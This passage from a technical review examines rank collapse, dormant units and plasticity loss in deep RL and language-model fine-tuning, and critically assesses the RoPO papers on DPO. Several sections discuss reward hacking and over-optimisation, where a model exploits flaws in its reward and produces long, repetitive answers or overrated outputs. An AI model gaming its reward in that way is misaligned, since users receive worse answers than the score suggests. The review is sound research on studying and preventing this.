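where $m$ is a bound on the strength of the attention part and $\lambda$ is positive. If $\lambda = m$, the guaranteed fraction is just under a quarter per layer, or about a millionth after ten layers. If $\lambda$ is nine times $m$, about 12% is guaranteed to remain after ten layers. A proof that rules out total collapse can therefore still allow a great deal of shrinkage.

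Wu and colleagues refuted Dong and colleagues' claim that layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state, plays no role in rank collapse. With normalisation, tokens still converge if the value matrices are orthogonal, meaning they only rotate or reflect vectors, but with other value matrices the tokens can settle into a state of any rank from one to full. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves that under mild conditions normalisation leaves the rank of the centred states unchanged, and that a skip connection around attention raises the rank of almost any input that lacks full rank. These theorems concern ordinary rank, so the effective rank can still be very low.

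Fine-tuning leaves the skip connections in place, so attention alone gives little reason to expect fine-tuning to cause a collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) tested this kind of collapse in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters. Weakening a skip connection caused a collapse. With the skip connection intact, a collapse was caused neither by larger initial weights nor by a gradual increase in weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero). A burst of high learning rate did lower the rank. In the collapsed networks, an extra loss term designed to restore rank failed because almost none of its gradient reached the attention weights that were completing the collapse. Restoring the skip connection brought the rank back, but the loss stayed worse than a healthy network's, so a recovery in rank does not prove that a model has recovered its abilities.

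### Why rank can rise and then fall

Other arguments start from gradient descent. *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* reports that the large singular values of weight matrices grow much faster than the small ones in image, speech and language models, which lowers the matrices' effective rank. Weight decay strengthens this effect, though the evidence is about weights rather than hidden states.

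Li and colleagues built a toy model to explain why the effective rank of hidden states rises and later falls during pretraining. One matrix turns each input into a feature vector, which stands in for the last hidden state. A second matrix holds one weight vector per class, which stands in for a token, and training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a language model. For an example of class $c$, gradient descent moves the feature vector $f$ at the rate

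$$\dot f = \eta\Big(w_c - \sum_j \alpha_j w_j\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the probability that the model currently gives that class. The feature vector moves towards the correct class's weight vector and away from the average of all of them, weighted by the model's predictions. The weight vectors move by a matching rule.

If the two matrices start in balance, they keep the same singular values and share the same directions in feature space. Each singular value then changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

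$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i$$

Here $g_i$ measures how strongly the model's remaining errors push along direction $i$. Early in training, the size of the largest class limits $g_i$. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns frequent tokens first and tends to store new information in directions that are already strong.

Effective rank stays the same when all singular values grow in proportion. If singular values of 4 and 2 both double, the gap between them doubles, but their shares of the total don't change. Effective rank changes only if $g_i$ differs between directions, which in the toy model depends on the class frequencies and the number of dimensions. The model first separates the frequent classes. As it becomes more confident about them, the features spread out and effective rank rises. The rare classes separate later. If there are too few dimensions to give them their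 own directions, the model reuses existing ones, mainly the strongest. After about 200 steps, the largest singular value grew faster than the second, and effective rank fell.

Effective rank kept rising instead of falling when every class had the same number of examples, and also when the features had three dimensions for four classes, which is just enough for the simplex described earlier. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, effective rank rose and soon levelled off, and if the classes were also unequal in size, the model learned only the most frequent ones.

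In this model, effective rank falls as rare classes are learned, and the fall is not a sign of overfitting. However, the model cannot represent overfitting, because its inputs are orthogonal and training on one example has no effect on the output for another. A new input orthogonal to all the training inputs would keep the feature vector it had before training, so nothing would generalise. Li and colleagues call the orthogonality assumption unrealistic and present it as a starting point. They also assume that the encoder is linear and that the model initially gives every class equal probability. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already predicts well and has strong directions, and the theory does not determine whether its rank should then rise or fall.

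### DPO as a contrastive loss

Li and colleagues measured a rise in effective rank during DPO, and they explain it by an analogy with contrastive learning. Contrastive methods for images train a network to give two altered copies of one image similar vectors, and different images dissimilar ones. Earlier work had found that this increases the complexity of the representations. The DPO loss for one pair can take the same form:

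$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c-\beta\Delta_r) = -\log\frac{e^{\beta\Delta_c}}{e^{\beta\Delta_c}+e^{\beta\Delta_r}}$$

The right-hand side is a contrastive loss with the chosen response as the positive example and the rejected response as the only negative one.

The DPO loss has exactly the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example, but this proves little about the geometry of the model's representations. The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models and the loss for two-class logistic regression also have this form. In contrastive learning for images, the score is usually the similarity between two vectors, so the loss acts directly on how those vectors are arranged. In DPO, the score is a change in log-probability, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores.

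The number of negatives also affects how many directions a network needs. To push four vectors equally far apart, it needs three. With one negative per example, it could place every chosen response at one end of a line and every rejected response at the other, and get all pairs correct with an effective rank of 1. Widening the gap can raise or lower the effective rank, depending on which direction the model uses. In the worked example with variances 7, 1, 1 and 1, growth along the largest direction lowered the effective rank, but raising one of the small variances to 7 would increase it from 2.56 to 2.92.

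A better argument for expansion is based on the tokens in the responses. At each position in a chosen response, DPO pushes the last hidden state in the same direction as the cross-entropy rule above, but less strongly as the gap grows. In a rejected response, it pushes the opposite way. Thousands of varied responses contain many different tokens, so the pushes point in many directions. But this argument depends on the variety of the text, and it applies equally to SFT, which has no negative examples.

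### More detail does not always help a reward model

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector, called the embedding, and then turns that vector into a reward. Two responses with the same embedding therefore get the same reward. A richer embedding avoids this, but it can also expose disagreements among people that no single reward can represent.

Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of two-thirds requires a reward gap of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but they add up to zero for any set of rewards. A reward model does best by scoring all three responses equally, which gives a loss 0.057 higher per comparison than if it could predict the true proportions.

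Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that this excess loss always splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

For a given pair, $\bar p$ is the average probability that people prefer the first response, $\tilde p$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same in the embedding, and $\hat p$ is the probability that the reward model predicts. The embedding loss is the information the embedding discards. The agreement cost is the part of the remaining preferences that the rewards do not fit. If the embedding gives A, B and C the same vector, all of the 0.057 is embedding loss. If it separates them, all of it is agreement cost,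 so the extra detail does not reduce the total.

When an embedding gains dimensions without losing information, the paper's lower bound on embedding loss falls or stays the same, while its bound on agreement cost rises or stays the same. The same split applies to DPO. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so very small and very large representations can both be suboptimal.

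The decomposition does not prove that a richer embedding must do worse. If the richer embedding contains everything in the smaller one, the scoring function can ignore the additions, so with unlimited data and no restriction on that function, the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. If an embedding of intermediate richness does best, the cause must be limited data, restrictions on the scoring function, or imperfect training. Jing Dong and colleagues also show that training the embedding and the reward together, while shifting the responses towards those with high rewards, need not find the optimum. Such training can settle only where the reward gives all the remaining responses the same score.

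Higher rank is always better only if every added distinction helps, and the cycle is a counterexample. Effective rank also doesn't measure which responses the embedding separates, which is what the theorem is about. Three responses at 1, 2 and 3 on a line are all separate with an effective rank of 1, while a high-rank embedding may still merge two responses that need to be distinguished.

### No derivation of reward hacking from low rank

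*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of over-optimisation that does not involve rank. It studies a reward that depends on a single hidden direction of the input. The reward model learns well when a constant fraction of its units' weight vectors line up with that direction. Yang and colleagues call this kind of clustering neuron collapse, but in this setting it accompanies good learning.

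Reward errors are dangerous because the best solution to the RLHF objective weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, overestimating a response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 148. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average for ordinary text and still make the language model strongly favour overrated responses. If developers also use an imperfect proxy to weight training examples, its errors narrow the range of $\beta$ that works.

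None of these results derives reward hacking from low effective rank in the hidden states. The closest is the embedding loss. If a reward model gives a good and a bad response the same embedding, a language model can produce the bad one without losing reward. But giving two responses the same embedding is different from having low effective rank, and the embedding belongs to the reward model, not the language model being trained. The argument also doesn't apply to a verifier that runs unit tests, because it has no embedding. Theorists have derived rank loss from the training method in bootstrapped value learning, where a network learns from its own predictions, but SFT and DPO do not work this way. To connect low rank with reward hacking, a theory would have to show that fine-tuning removes variation from the language model's hidden states even with skip connections intact, and that the lost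 directions are the ones that distinguish real solutions from exploits.

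## Experiments in deep reinforcement learning, where the idea began

The claim that falling rank predicts failure comes from research on networks that learn to play video games. In 2020, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these networks lose rank during training and that their scores usually fall as their rank does. Later experiments reproduced this in some settings, but the link between rank and score depended on the activation function, the learning rate and the length of training.

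### Networks that learn from their own predictions

One common approach to such games is to train a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. In a method called bootstrapping, the network's training targets come partly from its own output, so they change whenever the network changes. The target for an action is the immediate reward plus the network's slightly discounted estimate for the best next action. If an action earns 1 point, the network values the best next action at 10, and the discount is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

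Kumar and colleagues tracked the activations of the last hidden layer, called the network's features, on Atari games, simulated robots and small grid mazes. After an early period of learning, the features' threshold rank fell in all three. In offline training, where the network learns from a fixed set of recorded games, Atari networks often ended with only 20 to 100 of their 512 directions in use, and scores generally fell along with the rank. Four times as much data did not prevent this. In online training, where the network learns while it plays, the collapse came earlier if the network took more gradient steps per move. They called the effect implicit under-parameterisation, because a large network starts to behave like a small one while keeping all its parameters.

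The grid mazes gave the best evidence that the lost directions mattered, because the researchers could calculate the true values there. They fitted a linear function to predict these values from the features. Its error grew as the rank fell, and by the end of training it could not predict the values at all.

To find the cause, they changed one part of the training at a time. Rank still collapsed when they reinitialised the network before each round of fitting, and when the network only evaluated a fixed player instead of trying to improve it. Rank did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards the player went on to collect.

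Their explanation is that each round of fitting reproduces the strong directions better than the weak ones, and the next round uses the result as its target. In the extreme case, the network only relearns its own outputs. If each round then keeps 90% of a strong component and 50% of a weak one, ten rounds leave 35% of the strong component and 0.1% of the weak one. Real training also brings in rewards at every round, so the rank can rise between rounds even while it falls overall. The effect should be strongest when the network is close to the correct values, because its targets are then almost copies of its own predictions.

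Kumar and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty equal to the square of the features' largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. In offline training on 5% of the recorded data, the penalty improved the standard algorithm, DQN, on all 16 Atari games they tried, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an algorithm designed for offline data, on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. In online training, the median score rose by 20.6% for the Rainbow algorithm but fell by 11.5% for DQN. The gains do not isolate the effect of rank, because halving every feature would cut the penalty by three-quarters and leave the rank unchanged.

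### Where the correlation disappears

Gulcehre and colleagues tested the link on a much larger scale. They trained offline value networks on Atari, small diagnostic tasks and a 3D navigation game, and varied the activation function, learning rate, loss and amount of data. One group of Atari runs lasted 20 million gradient steps and covered 128 variations of these settings.

In a comparison of one algorithm at a few learning rates, networks with higher rank tended to score higher. This correlation vanished and almost reversed across a pool of many models and settings. Some networks with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best ones in the first comparison, and some with a high rank played badly.

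Much of the difference came from the activation function. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, while a tanh unit maps its input smoothly to a value between −1 and 1. Across 256 configurations on two games, rank and score correlated strongly in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, ReLU networks with above-median rank scored 1.15 higher than the rest on a normalised scale, compared with 0.19 for tanh networks. On Asterix, where rewards are frequent, the differences were 0.09 for ReLU and 0.01 for tanh.

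ReLU networks are vulnerable to collapse because their units can die. A unit whose weighted input is negative for every example always outputs zero, receives no gradient and usually stays that way. If 500 of a layer's 512 units are dead, the layer's rank cannot exceed 12. Rank closely followed the number of dead units in these experiments, which may be the main reason it predicted scores in ReLU networks.

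Within the first few updates, the rank often fell to single digits without harming the score, as the network learned simple behaviour. It then rose as the network learned to play well. In some long runs it collapsed again, this time with many dead units and falling scores. A low rank could therefore mean that a network had barely begun to learn or that it had broken down. This is why, after long training, ranks were low at both the smallest and the largest learning rates.

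Several changes raised the rank without improving play. Replacing ReLU with tanh raised it by about 67 directions on average. An extra contrastive loss with a large enough weight prevented the collapse but lowered the scores. Networks that learned to imitate the recorded players kept a higher rank than value networks, yet they scored lower and were less robust to shifted or rescaled images.

The imitation experiments also weakened the original explanation that bootstrapping causes collapse. At high learning rates, networks trained by imitation also developed dead units and lost rank, although they had no bootstrapped targets. This result is closer to language models than the bootstrapping explanation is, because SFT is also a form of imitation. But the imitating networks collapsed only when the learning rate was high enough to kill units, while value networks collapsed at lower rates.

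Even among ReLU networks that differed only in learning rate, the better warning sign changed during training. Gulcehre and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the highest rank, or the fewest dead units, and calculated the regret, which is how far the choice fell short of the best one. After 2 million steps, the average regret was 0.24 for rank and 0.45 for dead units. After 20 million steps, it was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units. (The paper defines a regret of 1 as the best outcome, but its discussion treats lower values as better, which is the usual meaning.)

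In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) interpret these results as showing that a collapse to a very small rank late in training identifies networks that have underfitted. The broader association between rank and performance is less reliable, because the learning rate and activation function can affect each separately.

### Dormant units and later learning

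Dead units are an extreme case of dormant units, which have a very low average activation. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues found in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN trained on Atari games. To find out why, they trained image classifiers. The number of dormant units fell when the labels were fixed, but when they shuffled the labels at intervals, it jumped at each shuffle. In offline training on games, where the data never change, dormancy still rose with the usual moving targets but fell with fixed random ones. Moving targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs, although Klein and colleagues describe conflicting views. Some researchers argue that new targets should require changes only to the last layer, whereas new inputs may force a network to relearn its features.

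Removing the dormant units during training did not lower the scores, so they contributed little or nothing to the current game. But when Sokar and colleagues took a trained network with many dormant units and trained it to copy a better player, its performance got worse over time, while a newly initialised network kept improving. Researchers call this a loss of plasticity, where plasticity is the ability to adapt to new data or targets. The comparison does not prove that dormant units were responsible, because the two networks also differed in other ways. For example, *SingularClip* (2026) describes how weights tend to grow during training, which makes each gradient step smaller relative to the weights and can eventually stall learning.

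Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo (for "recycling dormant neurons"), checks all the units at regular intervals. It gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, after which the unit can learn again. If the unit was completely inactive, the reset does not change the network's output, because the unit contributed nothing before the reset and contributes nothing immediately after it.

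Across 17 Atari games, DQN's scores collapsed when it took more gradient steps per move, but with ReDo the extra steps improved them. Making the layers two or four times as wide helped only slightly and left the share of dormant units about the same. Resetting randomly chosen units, or the most active ones, made performance collapse. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later found that large dense value networks developed more dormant units late in training, while large sparse ones, which have fewer connections, mostly avoided this.

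Recycling dormant units also raises the rank of the features. According to a survey by Klein and colleagues, researchers still do not know how dead units and rank collapse affect each other, or whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or just accompany it. They also report that general regularisation methods from supervised learning often work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity.

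### How PPO's safeguard fails

RLHF trains a policy, a network that chooses actions, which for a language model are tokens. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects a batch of the policy's behaviour and trains on it in several passes. For each action, PPO divides its probability under the current policy by its probability when the batch was collected. Once this ratio has moved beyond a limit, often 20% in either direction, PPO stops using that action to push its probability further. This mechanism, called clipping, should prevent sudden changes in the policy.

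Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, tested whether it also prevents a collapse. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks, with five random seeds for each setting. The main runs used separate networks for the policy and the value function. They varied the number of passes over each batch, so some policies took more gradient steps on the same data. They measured feature rank as the number of directions needed to cover 99% of the variance.

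The pre-activations of the last hidden layer, meaning the weighted inputs before the activation function, grew in every game and task. The rank of the policy's features eventually fell in five of the six games. In the robot tasks, rank fell in all four with ReLU and in three of the four with tanh, so tanh protected rank less here than in Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments. Scores collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. Extra passes made the pre-activations grow faster and the collapse come sooner. The size of the features could look stable because dying units offset the growth in pre-activations.

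By the end of a collapse on Atari, the units of the last hidden layer were dead, and the policy gave the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. The policy's entropy was high, so a researcher watching only for a loss of randomness would have missed this failure. On the game Phoenix, the value network still had a high rank when the policy collapsed, which suggests that the value network did not cause the failure.

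Clipping failed because it treats each action separately, while all the actions depend on the same weights. Moalla and colleagues show this with a toy model, given here with simple numbers. A policy has only one live feature left and chooses between two actions. The probability of the first action is $\sigma(d\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the value of the feature in the current state, $d$ is a learned weight, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The batch contains two states, with $\phi = 1$ and $\phi = 3$. At the start $d$ is 0, so the first action has a probability of 50% in both states. It turned out well in both, so training raises its probability, and clipping should stop the increase at 60%.

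The probability in the second state reaches 60% when $d$ is 0.135, and that state's own updates stop. The probability in the first state is still only 53%, so its updates keep raising $d$ to 0.405. The probability in the second state is then 77%, an increase of 54% instead of the permitted 20%. If each state had its own feature, updates for the first would not affect the second.

Probability ratios moved far outside the limits around the time of a collapse, but only once the features were very poor, with a rank roughly in single digits on Atari. Among policies with richer features, Moalla and colleagues found no significant correlation between the rank and how far the ratios went outside the limits.

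A proposed remedy, proximal feature optimisation (PFO), penalises the squared change in the pre-activations since the policy collected the batch. With PFO, on the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, the pre-activations stayed smaller, fewer units died, the rank was higher and the scores no longer collapsed. But PFO slows every change in the features and does not target the rank directly, so the slower change may have protected the policy, with the higher rank as a by-product.

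Another of their experiments shows that a higher rank is not always better. When the policy and the value function shared their hidden layers, the highest ranks on the same two games fell and the lowest rose, leaving the ranks moderately low. The policies broke PPO's limits less often, and the worst scores improved. But on Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing the layers collapsed both the rank and the score. The researchers then hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix to test whether rare rewards were the reason, and sharing the layers did harm there too.

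### A case where dormant units seemed to help

In the game experiments, the network trains on the same score that measures its performance, apart from some rescaling. A collapsed network fails because it earns too little reward, whereas a model that hacks its reward earns a lot of it. Becoming worse at pursuing reward would hurt a network's performance at Atari, but it might limit the damage when the reward is flawed.

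An experiment with an image generator supports this idea. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to raise a score that predicts how attractive people will find an image. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise over many steps, and a small five-layer network, the critic, learned to estimate the reward at each step. To detect over-optimisation, the researchers also scored the images with reward models not used in training. If these scores stall or fall while the training score rises, the generator is probably exploiting quirks of the training score.

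The share of dormant units in the critic rose slowly during training. Resetting the dormant units at intervals reduced their share but made over-optimisation worse. Resetting the whole critic also made over-optimisation worse, though by less. Resetting only the active units reduced over-optimisation, even though it left more units dormant. The researchers compared the variants at equal levels of training reward, so slower learning alone would not explain the difference.

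This is the opposite of the ReDo result, in which recycling dormant units helped and resetting active ones caused a collapse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dormant units regularise the critic, while active units carry a bias towards what the critic learned early in training. Both results make sense if recycling dormant units helps a network fit its reward more closely. A closer fit is useful in Atari, where the reward is the real goal, but harmful when the reward is an imperfect stand-in for human taste.

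The evidence for this is thin. Zhang and colleagues list only one random seed and used other reward models in place of human judges. The effect also appeared only in the critic. They fine-tuned the generator with LoRA, and the added layers had almost no dormant units. Resetting the least active units in those layers made no clear difference, and resetting the active ones made the generator forget what it had learned.

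### How far this applies to language models

The game-playing networks were mostly small, started from random weights and trained for a very long time. Gulcehre and colleagues' Atari runs took between 2 million and 100 million gradient steps, whereas a typical SFT or DPO run takes thousands. Moalla and colleagues point out that their networks had no normalisation layers or weight decay and that none were transformers. Fine-tuning starts from a large network that already distinguishes many kinds of text. Even the small Qwen3-0.6B has an effective rank of 193 at the last layer, far above the single digits at which clipping failed in the PPO experiments, although those experiments used a different measure of rank.

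Moving targets are also less of a problem in SFT and DPO, because they train on fixed examples. RLHF with PPO is closer to the game experiments, because the model trains on text it generates and usually has a value network. But a value network with its own layers can lose rank while the language model does not. Many RLVR methods have no value network.

Some evidence suggests that language models lose plasticity too. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that GPT-style transformers with more than 100 million parameters, not counting embeddings, can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new text. Increasing model size delayed this loss but did not prevent it. The loss also seemed to occur after long, ordinary pretraining on an unchanging mix of data, so it appears not to require moving targets or a change of task.

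As the models lost plasticity, more units in their feedforward blocks had low activity, some attention heads collapsed and the weights grew. The study treats these changes as correlates, and any of them could be a side effect rather than a cause. The study tested how efficiently a model learns new text. A model could do badly on that test without overfitting its preference data or exploiting its reward, so a separate experiment would be needed to show whether dormant units are linked to those failures.

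## Weight vectors before and after direct preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues make the most direct claim that a change in a language model's geometry causes reward hacking. They argue that DPO causes the weight vectors within a layer to cluster, and that the resulting redundancy leads to long, repetitive answers and forgotten knowledge. They measured the clustering and the bad answers, but only inferred the redundancy.

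Yang, Jia and colleagues described the same symptoms in two papers: longer answers, less varied wording and lower accuracy on tasks learned earlier. They called the problem overfitting in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and reward hacking in their 2025 paper on RoPO.

The idea comes from researchers working on image generators, who proposed that the angles between weight vectors store part of what a network has learned. *HOFT* (Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fine-tuning methods based on the related hypothesis that a good fine-tuned model should have nearly the same hyperspherical energy as the pretrained one.

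### Energy before and after training

Besides the value weights described earlier, an attention layer has query and key weights, which determine how strongly each token attends to the others. In their 2024 pilot, Yang and colleagues calculated the energy of all three before and after DPO. They first added up the absolute changes across layers for several values of $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. The total was generally larger when $\beta$ was smaller. Because falls in energy add to the total just as rises do, it shows that the angles changed but not whether the weight vectors clustered.

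In a layer-by-layer analysis with $\beta = 0.1$, energy rose in the middle and high layers, most clearly for the query and value weights, and fluctuated in the low layers.

In the 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues added a comparison with SFT, using the query and value weights of the first two layers (0 and 1). SFT lowered the energy and DPO raised it, with a larger rise when $\beta$ was smaller. They argue that SFT teaches the model new things and spreads out its weight vectors, and that DPO then damages this arrangement. They also plotted one layer's weight vectors with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions, and the points looked denser after DPO. The plot adds little evidence because t-SNE distorts distances and densities.

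The two papers do not fit together well, because the contrast between SFT and DPO comes from layers 0 and 1. These are low layers, where the pilot found that energy was unstable and did not rise consistently, so the direction of the change was least reliable there.

The link with $\beta$ is also weak evidence of causation. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, which should increase almost any measure of weight change as well as the side effects of training. Energy and answer length could therefore rise together even if neither affected the other.

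### How RoPO keeps the angles fixed

If clustering causes the damage, preventing it should help. RoPO, short for weights-rotated preference optimisation, keeps the DPO loss and restricts how the weights can move. It starts from the SFT model and changes only the query and value matrices. In each matrix, it splits every unit's weight vector $w_i$ into a length $m_i$ and a direction $\hat w_i$, a vector of length 1. It freezes the directions and trains a single orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects all of them together:

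$$w_i' = m_i R\hat w_i, \qquad R^\top R = I$$

The lengths $m_i$ can change separately for each unit. The angle between any two weight vectors stays the same, because

$$(R\hat w_i)\cdot(R\hat w_j)=\hat w_i^\top R^\top R\,\hat w_j=\hat w_i\cdot\hat w_j$$

Hyperspherical energy depends only on the directions, so it stays exactly where SFT left it.

Training a large matrix while keeping it orthogonal takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues build $R$ from simpler pieces. Two are Householder reflections, which each mirror the whole space and need one trainable vector. The rest are Givens rotations, which each turn the space by a trainable angle in the plane of two neighbouring coordinates. At the start, the reflections cancel out and all the angles are zero, so the model behaves exactly like the SFT model. After training, the researchers multiply $R$ into the weights, so RoPO does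 not slow the finished model down.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, RoPO trains 16,383 parameters, LoRA trains 32,768 at the rank used in these experiments (4), and full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million. Across the whole model, RoPO trains about 0.015% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

This constrains only the weights, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a constraint on the hidden states. Rotating the weight vectors together preserves every angle between them but can still collapse the layer's output. In the first section, the clustered weight vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) gave outputs with an effective rank of 2 on the inputs (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 10) and (−1, −10). Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−0.1, 1) and (0.1, 1). They are still 11 degrees apart, so the energy is the same, but the outputs for the same inputs are now (9.9, 10.1), (−10.1, −9.9),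 (10.1, 9.9) and (−9.9, −10.1), which lie almost on a line and have an effective rank of 1.001.

For the same reason, the angles cannot encode all of a layer's knowledge. What a unit responds to depends on how its weight vector aligns with the incoming hidden states, and a large rotation would change that alignment for every unit.

### Results against other methods

Yang and colleagues trained three base models with SFT on chat data, then trained them on preference pairs. They compared RoPO with full DPO, DPO restricted by LoRA, and several methods that change the loss. These include identity preference optimisation (IPO), the fixed-gap method mentioned earlier, as well as SamPO and LD-DPO, which reduce the extra influence of long responses on the DPO loss.

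GPT-4o judged each model's answers against GPT-4's on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the researchers multiplied each win rate by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to the model's. The MT-Bench column below uses this length-weighted rate, and the AlpacaEval 2 column uses that benchmark's own length-controlled rate.

They tested forgetting in two experiments. In the first, they trained Llama-3-8B on eight commonsense tasks, reaching an average accuracy of 85.0%, then put it through SFT and preference training on chat data and retested it on those tasks. In the second, they trained it on mathematics and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), ARC (science) and HellaSwag (commonsense). The first three columns of results are for Mistral-7B and the rest are for Llama-3-8B.

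| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (%) | MT-Bench answer length | Commonsense (%) | GSM8K (%) | ARC (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.5 | 12.8 | 808 | – | 75.1 | 58.9 | 81.3 |
| DPO | 9.7 | 14.8 | 1,591 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| IPO | 5.0 | 11.1 | 929 | 85.1 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 81.1 |
| SamPO | 11.2 | 22.1 | 1,286 | 84.2 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 80.6 |
| LD-DPO | 10.8 | 20.6 | 1,087 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 57.8 | 80.0 |
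| DPO with LoRA | 6.2 | 16.0 | 920 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 81.1 |
| RoPO | 11.4 | 24.0 | 970 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 58.7 | 81.3 |

RoPO has the best score in this table, or ties for it, in every column except answer length and ARC, where the SFT model is slightly ahead. Some of its leads are small. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its 1.9-point lead over SamPO amounts to roughly one or two questions. On Llama 2 13B, RoPO led the next-best method on MT-Bench by 4.0 points.

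The size of the lead also depends on which methods are compared. In an abstract posted in August 2025, Yang and colleagues report a gain of up to 3.27 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.2 to 7.5 on MT-Bench, but the corresponding figures in the paper's abstract are 0.5 and 1.9 to 4.0. Without SamPO, LD-DPO and another strong method, WPO, the leads in the full results would be 3.3, 6.7 and 7.4, so the larger figures may come from an earlier draft that compared fewer methods.

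Length weighting accounts for much of RoPO's advantage over plain DPO on Mistral-7B. DPO's MT-Bench answers were 64% longer than RoPO's, and RoPO's weighted score was 62% higher than DPO's. Without the weighting, RoPO and DPO would have almost equal win rates, and SamPO's would be about 22% higher than RoPO's. RoPO's result still has some value, because a shorter answer of equal quality is usually better and the judge is biased towards long ones. On Llama 2 13B, the answers were similar in length and RoPO scored 22.4 against 15.0 for DPO, so length does not explain the gain there. Yang and colleagues also had five people compare answers from the Llama-3-8B models and report a statistically significant result in RoPO's favour.

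Plain DPO caused little forgetting. It lost 1.2 points on the commonsense tasks, 1.7 on ARC and 0.3 on HellaSwag. Other methods, such as R-DPO, caused larger losses. R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO and averaged 70.4% on the commonsense tasks. On one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 25%, whereas a model that had forgotten the answers and was guessing would score about 50%. Yang and colleagues found that some models wrote out the content of an answer instead of choosing an option, or replied that they did not know. Some of the drop in scores therefore comes from not answering in the expected format, rather than from lost knowledge.

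The commonsense results also omit the model after SFT on chat data but before preference training, so readers cannot tell which stage caused the forgetting. The 2024 paper lists a model labelled SFT with an average accuracy of only 57.9%, but does not specify whether this model had received the commonsense training. If it had, DPO restored most of the lost accuracy.

### Whether fixed angles explain the results

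To show that clustering causes the symptoms, one would compare two DPO runs that differ only in whether the angles can change. RoPO and full DPO also differ in how much they train. Full DPO trains every weight, whereas RoPO trains only a small number of parameters in two kinds of matrix. RoPO might therefore forget less simply because it changes the model less.

DPO with LoRA is a closer comparison to RoPO than full DPO is, because it also trained only the query and value matrices, with few parameters, but it does not keep their angles fixed. Its commonsense average was 85.0%, the same as before chat training, compared with 85.4% for RoPO and 83.8% for full DPO. On ARC, RoPO beat full DPO by 1.5 points, and LoRA recovered 1.0 of them. LoRA's answers on MT-Bench were slightly shorter than RoPO's, and Yang and colleagues (2024) found that they were about as varied. A small update therefore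 removed most of the symptoms without fixing the angles.

LoRA did worse at the task DPO is meant to teach. It scored 16.0 on MT-Bench with Mistral-7B, against 24.0 for RoPO. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B it scored 9.4, below both RoPO (13.7) and full DPO (11.6). LoRA may have done worse because it learned less from the preference data, which would also explain why it forgot so little. RoPO's learning rate was 50 times LoRA's, but the two methods train different kinds of parameters, so the rates are not directly comparable. IPO, which trained all the weights, shows a similar trade-off. It kept an average of 85.1% on the commonsense tasks but scored only 7.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

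The clustering explanation could still hold if LoRA also preserves most of the angles. LoRA leaves every matrix except the query and value matrices unchanged, and a small update may hardly change the angles in those two. Calculating the energy of the LoRA models would test this, but Yang and colleagues compared energies only for SFT and DPO.

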